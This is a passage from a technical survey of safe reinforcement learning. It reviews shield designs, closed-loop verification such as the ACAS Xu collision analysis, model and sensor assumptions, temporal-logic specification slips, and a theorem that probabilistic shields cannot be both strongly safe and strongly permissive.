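Anderson and colleagues accept that a learning agent needs a shield, but they argue that a fixed one can restrict exploration more than necessary. Their system, REVEL, updates the shield as the policy improves. In state s it takes the action

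h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

Here f is a neural network and g is the shield's own controller, which uses a simple linear formula in each part of the state space. As in the Simplex architecture, g serves as the fallback. The set φ contains states in which g can provably keep the system safe, and P#(s, a) contains every state that action a could lead to in the worst case.

Engineers supply the first g by hand, with a proof that it is safe. REVEL then repeats three steps:

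1. It trains the network f to imitate g.
2. It improves f by ordinary reinforcement learning. This can't make the system unsafe, because g and φ stay the same.
3. It fits a new g that imitates the improved policy as closely as possible while remaining provably safe, and calculates a new φ.

The verifier only has to handle the linear formulas. This matters because Anderson and colleagues found that the best tools of 2020 could not verify any of their neural networks within half an hour.

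REVEL outperformed a fixed shield on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on two of them. One task was to follow another car as closely as possible. The policy with the fixed shield slowed down earliest, while REVEL's policy closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing. The policies from CPO and the ordinary algorithm crashed. REVEL's main drawback is its computing time. On eight of the tasks, updating the shield took an average of 87% of that time. In the worst case, the shield took seven hours and the network took 16 minutes.

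Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the average cost of the shields can be from that of the best possible one. After T rounds, the difference is at most of order

σ√(1/T + δ) + β + Lζ,

where σ measures the noise in the training updates, δ the error in fitting each new shield, β the bias from sampling and L how sharply the slope of the cost can change. The probability that the shield has to step in is at most ζ. More rounds of training don't reduce the last term, because the network learns nothing useful from steps where the shield acts in its place. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is not true in general, but it does explain why a shield that intervenes often can slow down learning.

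### Learning behind a fixed shield

A fixed shield can also speed up learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, includes a demonstration with two drones in a grid world. The agent flies one drone and has to deliver a package without hitting a building or the other drone. The shield's designers assume that the other drone is trying to cause a collision.

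In results averaged over five training runs, the agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward as the shielded agent. But the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time and never collided. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

A second demonstration had a less favourable result. A single drone flew near buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. The team tried shields that limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. With the 3% and 5% limits, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield. With the 0% limit, it had to fly all the way around a building and earned a lower reward.

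Post-shields can also confuse the learning algorithm. If the agent chooses to accelerate but the shield brakes, the algorithm may attribute the result of braking to acceleration. The article recommends recording the action that the shield carried out. It also warns that an agent may understand its task less well if it never experiences unsafe states.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues tested shields in six small grid worlds where the agent can't observe everything, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. A program keeps a list of all the states the agent could be in, given what it has seen and done so far. The shield allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, whichever listed state it is actually in. To build the shield, engineers need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

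The team also tried giving the agent the list without the shield. This helped the agent learn, but less than the shield did, and the agent still made unsafe choices. Even after training, agents without a shield sometimes acted unsafely.

Carr and colleagues explain the faster learning with an example. Suppose an agent's first move takes it to one of three regions: a dead end, one that always leads to the goal, or one that carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that moves at random enters the good region in a third of its runs, and may take a long time to discover that the others are worse. A shield that blocks both dead ends and disasters sends it to the good region every time.

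### Taking the shield away

Engineers may want to remove a shield after training, for example because it is too cautious or because the policy is simpler to verify without it. Carr and colleagues compared removing the shield suddenly with phasing it out. After a sudden removal, the agent remembered some good decisions, but it had relied too heavily on the shield and still had to learn to avoid some unsafe actions. When they phased the shield out slowly, the agent could learn to imitate it, and they report that their agents remained safe without it.

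This supports the view that a policy can learn from a temporary shield to act safely on its own. But the guarantee ends once the shield is removed. After that, the only evidence of safety comes from tests in small grid worlds, and Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield mainly where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical for safety.

### Computing the shield separately

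REVEL derives each new shield from the neural policy. Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) argue in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this works well only when the network's goals are compatible with safety. With more complicated goals, they often couldn't obtain a linear controller they could verify.

The shield is built before training, without reference to the network. A standard method from control theory generates a set of linear controllers that each keep the system close to a safe state. A search program then looks for a schedule that switches between them every 100 steps. For each schedule, it calculates every state the system could reach over the next 500 or 1,000 steps under bounded noise, and accepts the schedule if none of those states is unsafe. The shield protects the system both during training and after deployment.

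This approach handled systems with up to 896 state variables, for which finding a verified shield took about 49 minutes on average. An earlier tool that imitates the neural policy found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of 20 benchmarks. However, the dynamics had to be linear, and the largest system was 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, so it was probably easier than a single machine with 896 interacting variables.

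Xiong and Jagannathan trained policies for systems with up to 224 variables. On the 23 benchmarks for which they give training results, the shielded agents had no violations, while ordinary training had anywhere from three violations to about 3.6 million. The shielded policies earned more reward than the ordinary ones on 19 benchmarks and 60% to 76% as much on the other four. Separating the safety proof from the network evidently helped the method scale, even though the shield was present throughout training.

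### Whether a shield lowers the final reward

Oh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, learning behind a shield does not reduce the performance the policy eventually reaches. They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Let Ω* be the largest safe set. A perfect shield, which they call a perfect safety filter, works like the one for the single-lane vehicle. It leaves an action alone if the action can lead only to states in Ω*, and otherwise replaces it with one that meets this condition.

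The policy trains with the shield in place, so each proposed action has the effect and the reward of the action that the shield carries out. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that a perfect shield exists, that every training run starts in Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the reward and the shield don't change over time. It has three parts:

1. The system never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm.
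2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes of this kind also converges with the shield in place.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return behind the shield, then the policy and shield together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The third part holds because a perfect shield never changes the actions of a safe policy. The best safe policy therefore earns the same return with the shield as without it, so the best return behind the shield is at least that high. It can't be higher, because any policy combined with the shield takes only safe actions. The two returns are therefore equal. The argument would still work if the shield blocked some safe actions, as long as the best safe policy never used them.

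The theorem is consistent with the wind demonstration, where the agent earned less under the zero-risk shield. If flying around the building was the best risk-free route, the demand for zero risk caused the loss, and any other method that met this demand would have lost that reward too.

The theorem also doesn't help the Particle World agent that got stuck at the shortcut, because that policy had trained without the shield. Oh and colleagues describe their policies as "agnostic" to the shield, but this means only that the policy receives no signal when the shield intervenes. It still learns from the results throughout training. The critics are therefore right that adding a shield after training can ruin a policy's performance, but training with the shield avoids this problem without relying on the network itself for safety.

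The conditions are hard to meet in practice. Few deep reinforcement-learning algorithms have a proof of convergence, and the theorem doesn't cover how long training will take. Oh and colleagues say that exact methods for computing the largest safe set become impractical beyond six continuous state variables. Their own experiments had more than 40 observed variables, so they used two approximate shields. One used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a safe stop.

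They tested both shields on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a wall. Over five training runs per task, the shield that simulated a stop had no violations. The one that used the network's estimate had some, but fewer than CPO or ordinary training. The final reward with either shield was at least as high as with those two methods, and on the circle task the car also learned faster and earned a higher reward with the simulation-based shield. That shield isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it blocks any action from which its own fallback can't stop the car, even if a better fallback could.

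## Whether a guarantee covers the whole system

A network verifier can check a driving policy without any information about the vehicle, so mistaken assumptions about brakes or wind can't invalidate the proof, but the proof covers only one decision at a time. The guarantee from a shield computed from a game covers whole runs, but only if the environment matches the model.

Marzari and colleagues call these two kinds of analysis step-wise and multi-step. They describe step-wise tools as the most mature, but warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up over a long run.

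### Collisions that single-decision proofs missed

Step-wise verifiers check, for example, that the ACAS Xu networks advise a turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. The system is meant to prevent collisions, but whether a turn prevents one depends on how the aircraft moves and on the advice that follows. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the networks and the aircraft together avoid collisions.

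The analysis used assumptions that favoured the system, so any failure it found can't be due to bad sensors or slow pilots. The sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The networks issue a new advisory every second. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, which is outside the system's range. A near mid-air collision occurs if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

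Like the shield computation for the single-lane vehicle, the method works backwards from the collisions. It rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so the networks receive only finitely many inputs and a program can run them on every one. It then divides all possible collisions into small groups (1,267,200 groups in the first attempt). For each group, it computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory, and keeps the states in which the networks would have given that advisory. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state where an encounter could begin.

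The first attempt usually found a collision within a minute. Since this was a collision of the rounded system, Bak and Tran replayed it with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four such cases:

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. |
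| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back in. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft started at different altitudes, and the system kept advising a right turn in the last few seconds. |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. |

The switch in the last case came when the intruder was directly behind and its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

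These collisions are compatible with the earlier proofs. In the 140 ft/s case, the system turned the aircraft as soon as it could, so a rule requiring a turn would not have helped. In the 114 ft/s case, the turn itself caused the collision almost a minute later. A rule about one advisory can't distinguish a turn that helps from one that eventually leads into the intruder's path.

Random simulation finds some of these failures, but not the more surprising ones. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters with the altitude difference held at zero and found about one collision in every 88,000. The aircraft's own speed never exceeded 452 ft/s in these collisions, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s. When the altitude difference changed during the encounter, simulation found only about one collision in every 21 million encounters.

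Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. An operator relying on the proof would have to deploy the rounding as well. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 ft/s, close 2,000 feet in that time, enough to pass through the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time. The networks were an early prototype, so the results don't show that later versions are unsafe.

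### Following the system forwards

Most closed-loop methods work forwards from a set of possible states. They bound the actions the policy could take there, use the environment model to calculate the next set, and repeat. Wu and colleagues trained their policies to make such proofs possible for up to 80 steps.

But the calculated sets tend to grow. Suppose a vehicle starts within one metre of the centre of its lane, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back to the centre, so the true range of positions halves. A crude analysis treats the first correction as a number between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, independent of the vehicle's position, and adds it to a position between −1 and 1, which gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps the calculated range extends almost 58 metres to either side, although the vehicle is within a millimetre of the centre.

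Better methods track how the correction depends on the position, just as linear bounds track the input inside a network. But they still overestimate a little at each step, and the next step starts from the overestimate. Marzari and colleagues note that the results get looser over longer runs. Splitting the states into smaller sets makes the results tighter but takes more computing time.

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps for policies that choose their actions at random. They group similar states into regions and find the lowest and highest probability of each action within each region. A solver then picks the values in these ranges that make failure most likely. For example, if accelerating is dangerous and the policy does it with a probability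 between 10% and 30% within a region, the solver uses 30%.

The shape of the regions can change the result substantially. In one test, the policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions, the method found a failure probability of up to 63%, but with octagonal regions it proved that the same policy could not fail. In a car-following task, the best bound on the failure probability was 3.1% over seven steps, which took about two and a half hours to compute. In a pendulum-balancing task, it was 5.7% over six steps. These were typically the longest runs the method could handle within three hours.

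### Proofs that don't follow every step

Checking a short piece of a long run is sometimes enough to prove something about the whole run. Mandal, Amir and colleagues tried several ways of doing this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. They used a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another while keeping to a speed limit of about 0.2 m/s, which rises slightly with distance.

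One method was k-induction, which checks k steps at a time from any state, not just a starting state. The team wanted to show that, for some k, the craft is either closer to its target or slower after k steps, by at least a fixed amount. It can't slow down forever, so it must eventually get closer. To check the k-step claim, a verifier links k copies of the policy and the equations of motion.

The original policy had two layers of 256 units. It failed the check in many regions, and in one counterexample the craft moved steadily away from its target for many steps before turning round. Mandal and colleagues changed the reward to favour direct routes and reduced each layer to 20 units. They had divided the states into 71 regions, and the verifier Marabou then proved the property in all of them, with k never having to exceed 12.

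This doesn't prove that the craft will dock. It could get closer once and then drift away again, and Mandal and colleagues leave ruling that out to future work. The argument also depends on the property holding in every state the craft reaches, but they checked only positions within 25 metres in each direction and speeds up to 0.2 m/s. A craft near the edge of this region could drift out before turning back.

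A neural Lyapunov barrier certificate worked better. This is a second network, V, which assigns a number to every state. Unlike a control barrier function that corrects actions at run time, this certificate is needed only for the proof. A verifier checks four conditions, for some constants α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0:

- V is at least γ in every state.
- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
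- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

Suppose γ is 0, β is 10, α is 12 and ε is 0.5. The craft starts with V at 10 or less, and V falls by at least 0.5 per step until the craft reaches the goal. V therefore never reaches 12, so the craft never enters an unsafe state. It also reaches the goal within 20 steps, because V can't fall below 0.

Each condition involves at most one step, so the verifier needs only one copy of the policy, even for a very long run. Mandal and colleagues train V and the policy together, add any counterexamples the verifier finds to the training data, and repeat until it finds none. They report that this guaranteed both docking and obeying the speed limit, and call these results their most complete.

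Methods based on reachable sets failed on the same task. One divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the craft might move to next. The resulting map contained loops and routes out of the region, many of them probably impossible for the real craft, and smaller cells didn't get rid of them.

All these closed-loop proofs need a model of the environment. The docking proofs use simplified equations of orbital motion, and the aircraft analysis assumes that turns are executed perfectly. A verifier that covers whole runs therefore loses its main advantage over a shield, which was not needing such a model.

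### When a shield's model is wrong

The proof for the single-lane vehicle assumes that a gust pushes it at most one extra cell. If a stronger gust can push it two, the shield still allows speed 2 with five free cells ahead. The strong gust would leave the vehicle with one free cell, and even an ordinary gust on the next step would then make it crash, however hard it braked. The proof is still correct for the road it models, but it doesn't guarantee safety on a road with stronger gusts or with hazards the model leaves out, such as a second vehicle.

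Shields that permit a small risk also depend on probabilities. Suppose engineers accept a 3% risk over 20 steps and have seen one crash in 1,000 trials of some action. If they take 0.1% as the true rate, they calculate a risk of about 2% for 20 such actions, so the shield allows them. But if the true rate is 0.3%, the risk is 5.8%, almost twice the limit. Even at that higher rate, about one in five sets of 1,000 trials would contain no more than one crash, so this mistake is easy to make.

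*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with a range. For one crash in 1,000 trials, the 95% range extends up to about 0.56%, which would mean a crash risk of almost 11% over 20 steps. The shield assumes the worst values in the ranges, so it would not allow 20 such actions until further trials narrowed the range.

The shield also keeps a budget for the remaining risk. Suppose the budget is 4%, and an action is equally likely to lead to a state that needs 6% or one that needs 1%. The average is 3.5%, so the shield allows the action. The paper proves that any policy obeying the shield meets the overall risk limit as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. It also proves that, under further conditions, the shield permits a policy almost as good as any that is safe for every value in the ranges.

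No number of trials without an outcome can prove that the outcome is impossible. The method therefore requires engineers to know either which outcomes are possible or the minimum probability of any possible outcome. If that minimum is 1%, 500 trials have less than a 1% chance of missing a given outcome. But a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 trials would violate that assumption, and 500 trials would almost certainly miss it.

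In tests on three simulated tasks, shields based on single estimates often exceeded the permitted risk when data were limited. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward until they had more data. With the smallest samples, a robust shield sometimes couldn't be built. Each safety figure came from 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, so the tests are only a rough check on the theory. The tests also used the same kind of simulator that had supplied the data, so they don't show what would happen if the real environment differed from it.

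### Learning the safe set from data

Probability ranges for individual transitions work when there are finitely many states. For continuous positions and speeds, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, learn a safe set of states that the agent can stay within for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, so only the weights have to be learned. Engineers must also supply a small initial set of states where safe actions are already known.

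A search through many candidate sets may settle on one that looks safe only by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore choose the set with one batch of data and certify it with a second, independent batch. The certificate is no longer valid if the second batch influenced the choice or if engineers keep reusing that batch for later updates. The horizon N also matters, because a guarantee of 99.9% for one step would still allow the agent to leave the set in almost every run of 4,000 steps.

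They tested the method on a version of Mountain Car with limits on position and speed, using two learning algorithms and 30 runs for each. For both algorithms, only nine of the 30 runs stayed within the limits throughout training without a shield, and all 30 did with one. Adding the shield raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 23 to 28 with one algorithm and lowered it from 23 to 20 with the other.

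The theory doesn't explain these results, however, because its main assumption is false for this task. The car's motion involves no chance, so a tiny change in its starting position can change the probability of an outcome from 0 to 1. The linear model, a weighted sum of smooth features, can't jump like that. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a compromise and don't claim that real systems follow it exactly. The 30 safe runs per algorithm are therefore ordinary test evidence, compatible on their own with up to about 9.5% of runs being unsafe.

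### What the sensors report

Most of these methods also assume that the system is given the position of every object. The shield for Seaquest, for example, read the submarine's depth directly from the simulator. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, instead built a shield for policies that see only images. Before the policy started learning, they trained an object detector to find the safety-relevant objects. At each step, the shield checks the proposed action against the detected positions and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one chosen at random.

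The guarantee requires the detector to be wrong by no more than a fixed distance, which the engineers add to the safety margin. Take a vehicle with speed v, maximum braking B and T seconds between decisions. If the measured gap to an obstacle is g and may be wrong by up to ε, an acceleration a is allowed only if

2B(g − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

This leaves room to travel for the T seconds until the next decision and then stop. At 8 m/s, with a decision every quarter of a second and braking of 4 m/s², travelling at constant speed until the next decision takes 2 metres and stopping takes another 8. If the detector may be wrong by half a metre, the measured gap has to be more than 10.5 metres.

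Hunt and colleagues tested this on four simple two-dimensional tasks. Agents took between about 3,700 and 14,000 unsafe actions per task during ordinary training, while the shielded agents took none. The shielded agents earned similar reward on three tasks and much higher reward on the fourth, following another vehicle.

A bound on the detector's error is hard to justify outside such simple scenes, although they call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. If the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, a larger safety margin wouldn't help. Their safety theorem is about the positions the detector reports, so it protects real objects only if the error bound holds. Verifying the network doesn't solve this problem, because a proof that covers every reading within half a metre of the true one doesn't cover a reading that omits the obstacle.

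### Rules that don't say what their writer meant

Even with perfect sensors and an exact model, the specification may be wrong. Greenman and colleagues published a study of people's misconceptions about temporal logic in 2023, and such errors are easy to make. The rule that an office robot must stay out of the conference room while the room is busy is □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C). Without the □, the formula looks almost the same but applies only to the first step of the run. A robot that waited outside for that step could then enter a busy room at any later step, and a verifier would correctly report that it had satisfied the formula.

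The paper by Hunt and colleagues contains a similar slip. In its introductory example, a vehicle at position x must not hit an obstacle at position o. The vehicle never reverses, so x never decreases. But the formula requires x − o to stay above the error margin, which puts the obstacle behind the vehicle from the start. The statement is true and a theorem prover should accept it, but it would be true even if the vehicle accelerated constantly. The sentence explaining the formula also has the inequality the wrong way round. Three of the four experiments used models that others had already verified, so the slip doesn't affect those results. But it shows that experts can write a true statement that doesn't address the danger they had in mind.

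One way to catch such mistakes is to test the rule on a controller that should fail, such as one that makes a vehicle always accelerate. If it passes, the rule is probably wrong. Another way is to look at complete runs, as Bak and Tran did. Few people would have thought to write a rule against turning back into the path of an aircraft coming from behind, but a rule against collisions covers that case.

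### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Rounding made some counterexamples in the verification competition valid on one machine but not on another. In the common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add up a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get different results from the same network, and a proof about exact numbers may not hold for either program.

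Bak and Tran note that rounding errors can make some verifiers unsound, citing the 2020 paper *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. Their method runs the actual network on every rounded input, so the check includes the network's rounding errors, provided the aircraft's computer does the arithmetic in the same way. The calculations that trace the aircraft's positions backwards still involve rounding.

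Rounding errors can affect shields too. The single-lane shield uses small whole numbers, which computers store exactly, but a barrier function or a braking formula uses fractions. Engineers can usually deal with this by adding a small margin. For an obstacle ten metres away, ordinary rounding errors are far smaller than a sensor error of half a metre. Rounding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of failures unless the network is very sensitive or someone has designed it to exploit rounding errors.

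### Finding out which gap matters most

The existing experiments can't show whether failures in practice come mainly from wrong models, wrong sensor readings or wrong rules. Most of the experiments run in simulators that use the same equations as the shield or the proof, so the model can hardly be wrong. Perception errors sometimes appear, as when the lidar missed obstacles in the tests by Kim and colleagues, but those tests also ran in a simulator.

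A more informative experiment would run a shielded or verified controller on a real machine and use separate instruments to record where everything actually was. After each failure, engineers could check four things:

- If the sensors were wrong by more than the proof allowed, perception failed.
- If the machine or its surroundings moved in a way the model ruled out, the model was wrong.
- If both were within their limits and every rule held, the rules missed the danger.
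- If repeating the calculation with exact numbers gives a different action, rounding played a part.

Part of what this requires already exists. Hunt and colleagues describe an earlier system by Fulton and Platzer with a monitor that compares each observed movement with the model and detects any mismatch. The shield built by Hunt and colleagues doesn't include such a monitor.

The main obstacle is the number of runs, since a controller that fails once in 10,000 runs would need about 300,000 to produce 30 failures. A shared benchmark would take fewer resources, but Marzari and colleagues report that no standard one exists for multi-step verification. Its designers could give the shield or verifier a slightly wrong model and camera images instead of exact positions, then measure how quickly each guarantee stops holding. A realistic comparison would still need measurements of how large these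 errors usually are on real machines.

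## Whether a shield can be safe without blocking safe behaviour

The shield for the single-lane vehicle never blocks a policy that is safe in every run the model allows. But this shield depends on a safe set, which is empty for many machines. If a drone's motor can fail at any moment, every state in the air can lead to a crash, so the backward computation marks them all as dangerous. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a model that leaves out rare sensor and actuator failures is too optimistic, but one that assumes sensors and actuators always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

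Engineers then have to accept some risk, so they specify that the probability of reaching a bad state must be at most ν, for example 0.05. They usually calculate this probability over only the steps in one mission or battery charge, because small risks add up over time.

This change has a cost. As Heck, Macák and colleagues proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a shield for such a specification cannot in general guarantee safety and also leave every safe policy alone. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.)

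### Limiting the risk of each step

The most common design looks at one decision at a time. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate for each action a in state s the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that is still achievable afterwards. Call this r(s, a), and let r\*(s) be its value for the safest action. The shield allows a if

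δ · r(s, a) ≤ r\*(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the shield never runs out of actions.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that looked ten steps ahead in the arcade game Pac-Man. On a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

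These improvements are large, but they don't guarantee safety for the whole run. The value r(s, a) is calculated as if every later choice will be as safe as possible, but the policy may choose less safe actions. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still break the specification with high probability.

An example from Heck and colleagues can be pictured as a three-stage drone delivery with a limit of ν = 0.2. In each of the first two stages, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of crashing or a detour with no risk. The third stage is a landing that always carries a 10% risk.

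If the drone takes the first shortcut and is careful afterwards, it crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, compared with 0.1 if it takes the detour. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the shortcut because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1. If the drone survives, the same two probabilities apply at the second stage, so the shield allows that shortcut too. But a drone that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, well above the limit of 0.2.

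Comparing each action's risk with a fixed threshold doesn't help. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends allowing an action if the lowest achievable risk afterwards is within the limit. Here that risk is 0.19 at both stages, so this shield also allows both shortcuts. The paper acknowledges the problem, but objects that the alternative blocks actions because of earlier risks "even when those risks were successfully averted". That objection is fair for a single drone that has survived the first shortcut, but with this shield an operator who set a 20% limit per delivery would lose about 271 drones in every 1,000.

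The windy-drone demonstration in the same article used threshold shields of this kind, and the agent did better with a 3% or 5% limit than with a 0% limit or no shield. Without a shield, it flew the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The 3% and 5% shields still let it fly between the buildings, only slightly further from the walls. Violations fell as the limit became stricter. However, the 3% limit applied to each step separately, so it did not guarantee that at most 3% of flights would crash.

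### Why no shield can have both guarantees

In the framework that Heck and colleagues use, a shield receives the history of the current run and the policy's proposed choice, and returns either that choice or another one. The history contains the states so far, the actions taken and, if the policy chooses at random, the probabilities it used. The shield has no other information about the policy. They define two properties:

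- **Strong safety:** whatever the policy, the policy and shield together reach a bad state with probability at most ν.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy reaches a bad state with probability at most ν on its own, the shield never changes any of its choices.

When ν = 0, the shield computed from a safe set is safe and does not block safe behaviour. A theorem shows that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, some five-state Markov decision process has no shield that does both.

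Take ν = 0.5. The five states are a start, a left state, a right state, a good end and a bad end. From the start, the system moves to the left or right state with equal probability. In each of these, the policy can choose a harmless action that leads to the good end or a fatal one that leads to the bad end. Three policies matter:

| Policy | Choice in the left state | Choice in the right state | Probability of the bad end |
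|---|---|---|---|
| L | fatal | harmless | 0.5 |
| R | harmless | fatal | 0.5 |
| LR | fatal | fatal | 1 |

Suppose a shield has both properties. Policy L is safe, so the shield must allow the fatal action in the left state. It must also allow the fatal action in the right state, because policy R is safe. The shield therefore never changes policy LR's choices, and LR is certain to reach the bad end. This contradicts strong safety, so no such shield exists.

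The shield can't distinguish L from LR in a run that goes left, because they behave identically there and differ only in what they would have done on the right. The probability of a bad end depends on all the branches a run could take, but the shield receives only one. With ν = 0 this problem disappears, because a single dangerous branch then makes a policy unsafe and justifies blocking it.

The argument for the theorem also works with less extreme probabilities. For ν = 0.1, let the first step lead to the bad end, the left state and the right state with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise to the good end. Policies L and R now fail with probability 0.1, and LR fails with probability 0.15, which is a much smaller violation.

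A shield's independence from the network is therefore also a limitation, because here it would need to know how the policy would behave elsewhere.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

One response is to keep strong permissiveness and weaken the safety guarantee. The optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have made the safest possible choices on every branch it didn't take. It keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

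incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (r(sₖ, dₖ) − r\*(sₖ)).

Here dₖ is the policy's choice in state sₖ, which may be random, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the history up to that point. Each term measures how much riskier the choice was than the safest one. The shield allows choices as long as the total stays within the budget ν − r\*(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

In the delivery example, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the policy tosses a coin to choose between the first shortcut and the detour, its lowest achievable risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. This is 0.045 above the minimum, which is within the budget, so the shield allows the coin toss. If the policy always takes the first shortcut, it uses 0.09 of the budget. The second shortcut would bring the total used to 0.171, so the shield blocks it and the overall risk stays at 0.19.

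But the optimistic shield can still allow an unsafe policy. Suppose the policy tosses the coin at the first stage and then always takes the second shortcut. The total reaches 0.0855 on the branch where it took and survived the first shortcut, and 0.09 on the branch where it took the detour. Neither exceeds 0.1, so the shield never intervenes. Yet the policy crashes with probability 0.2305, because the risks on the two branches add up.

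The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the policy would have made the most dangerous choices on every other branch. It starts from the worst possible risk, 0.271 in this example, and adds up how much the policy's choices have lowered it. It allows a risky choice only if this total, the incurred safety, is at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss lowers the worst case by only 0.0405, so the shield replaces it with the detour. If the policy itself chooses the detour, the worst case falls by 0.081, and the shield then allows the second shortcut.

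The pessimistic shield has strong safety, but it blocks some safe policies. For instance, it blocks a policy that tosses the coin and then always takes the second detour, even though that policy has a risk of only 0.145. In the five-state example, the pessimistic shield blocks both fatal actions, while the optimistic shield allows them.

Each shield still provides a weaker form of the guarantee it lacks. Along any single path, some safe policy could have made the choices the optimistic shield allows. The pessimistic shield changes a choice only if the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues show that the shield of Jansen and colleagues doesn't always have even these properties.

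### Choosing which safe policies to allow

A shield can be less restrictive than the pessimistic one and still have strong safety. In the five-state example, it could allow the fatal action on the left and block it on the right, which would allow policy L but not R. It could do the reverse, or allow the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists, but there are usually many, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

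Engineers can make that choice from a log of a policy's past behaviour. Each entry records a history and the choice the policy made next. The method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the log one entry at a time. It adds an entry to the allowed behaviour if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still has a risk of at most ν, and otherwise leaves it out. In the five-state example, if the log begins with the fatal action on the left, the method accepts it and later rejects the fatal action on the right.

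The resulting shield therefore depends on the order of the entries in the log, and accepting a useless choice early may rule out a useful one later. Every intermediate shield is safe, and with more data the shields approach a saturated one, though they may never reach it.

The method also works without an existing log. The first run uses the most cautious shield, and after each run the method tries to add the choices that the shield blocked. The updates have to wait until the run is over. A shield that started from the most cautious version and updated during the run would accept the fatal action on whichever side the run took. Policy LR would then reach the bad end every time, even though each version of the shield was safe on its own.

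### How much the shields blocked

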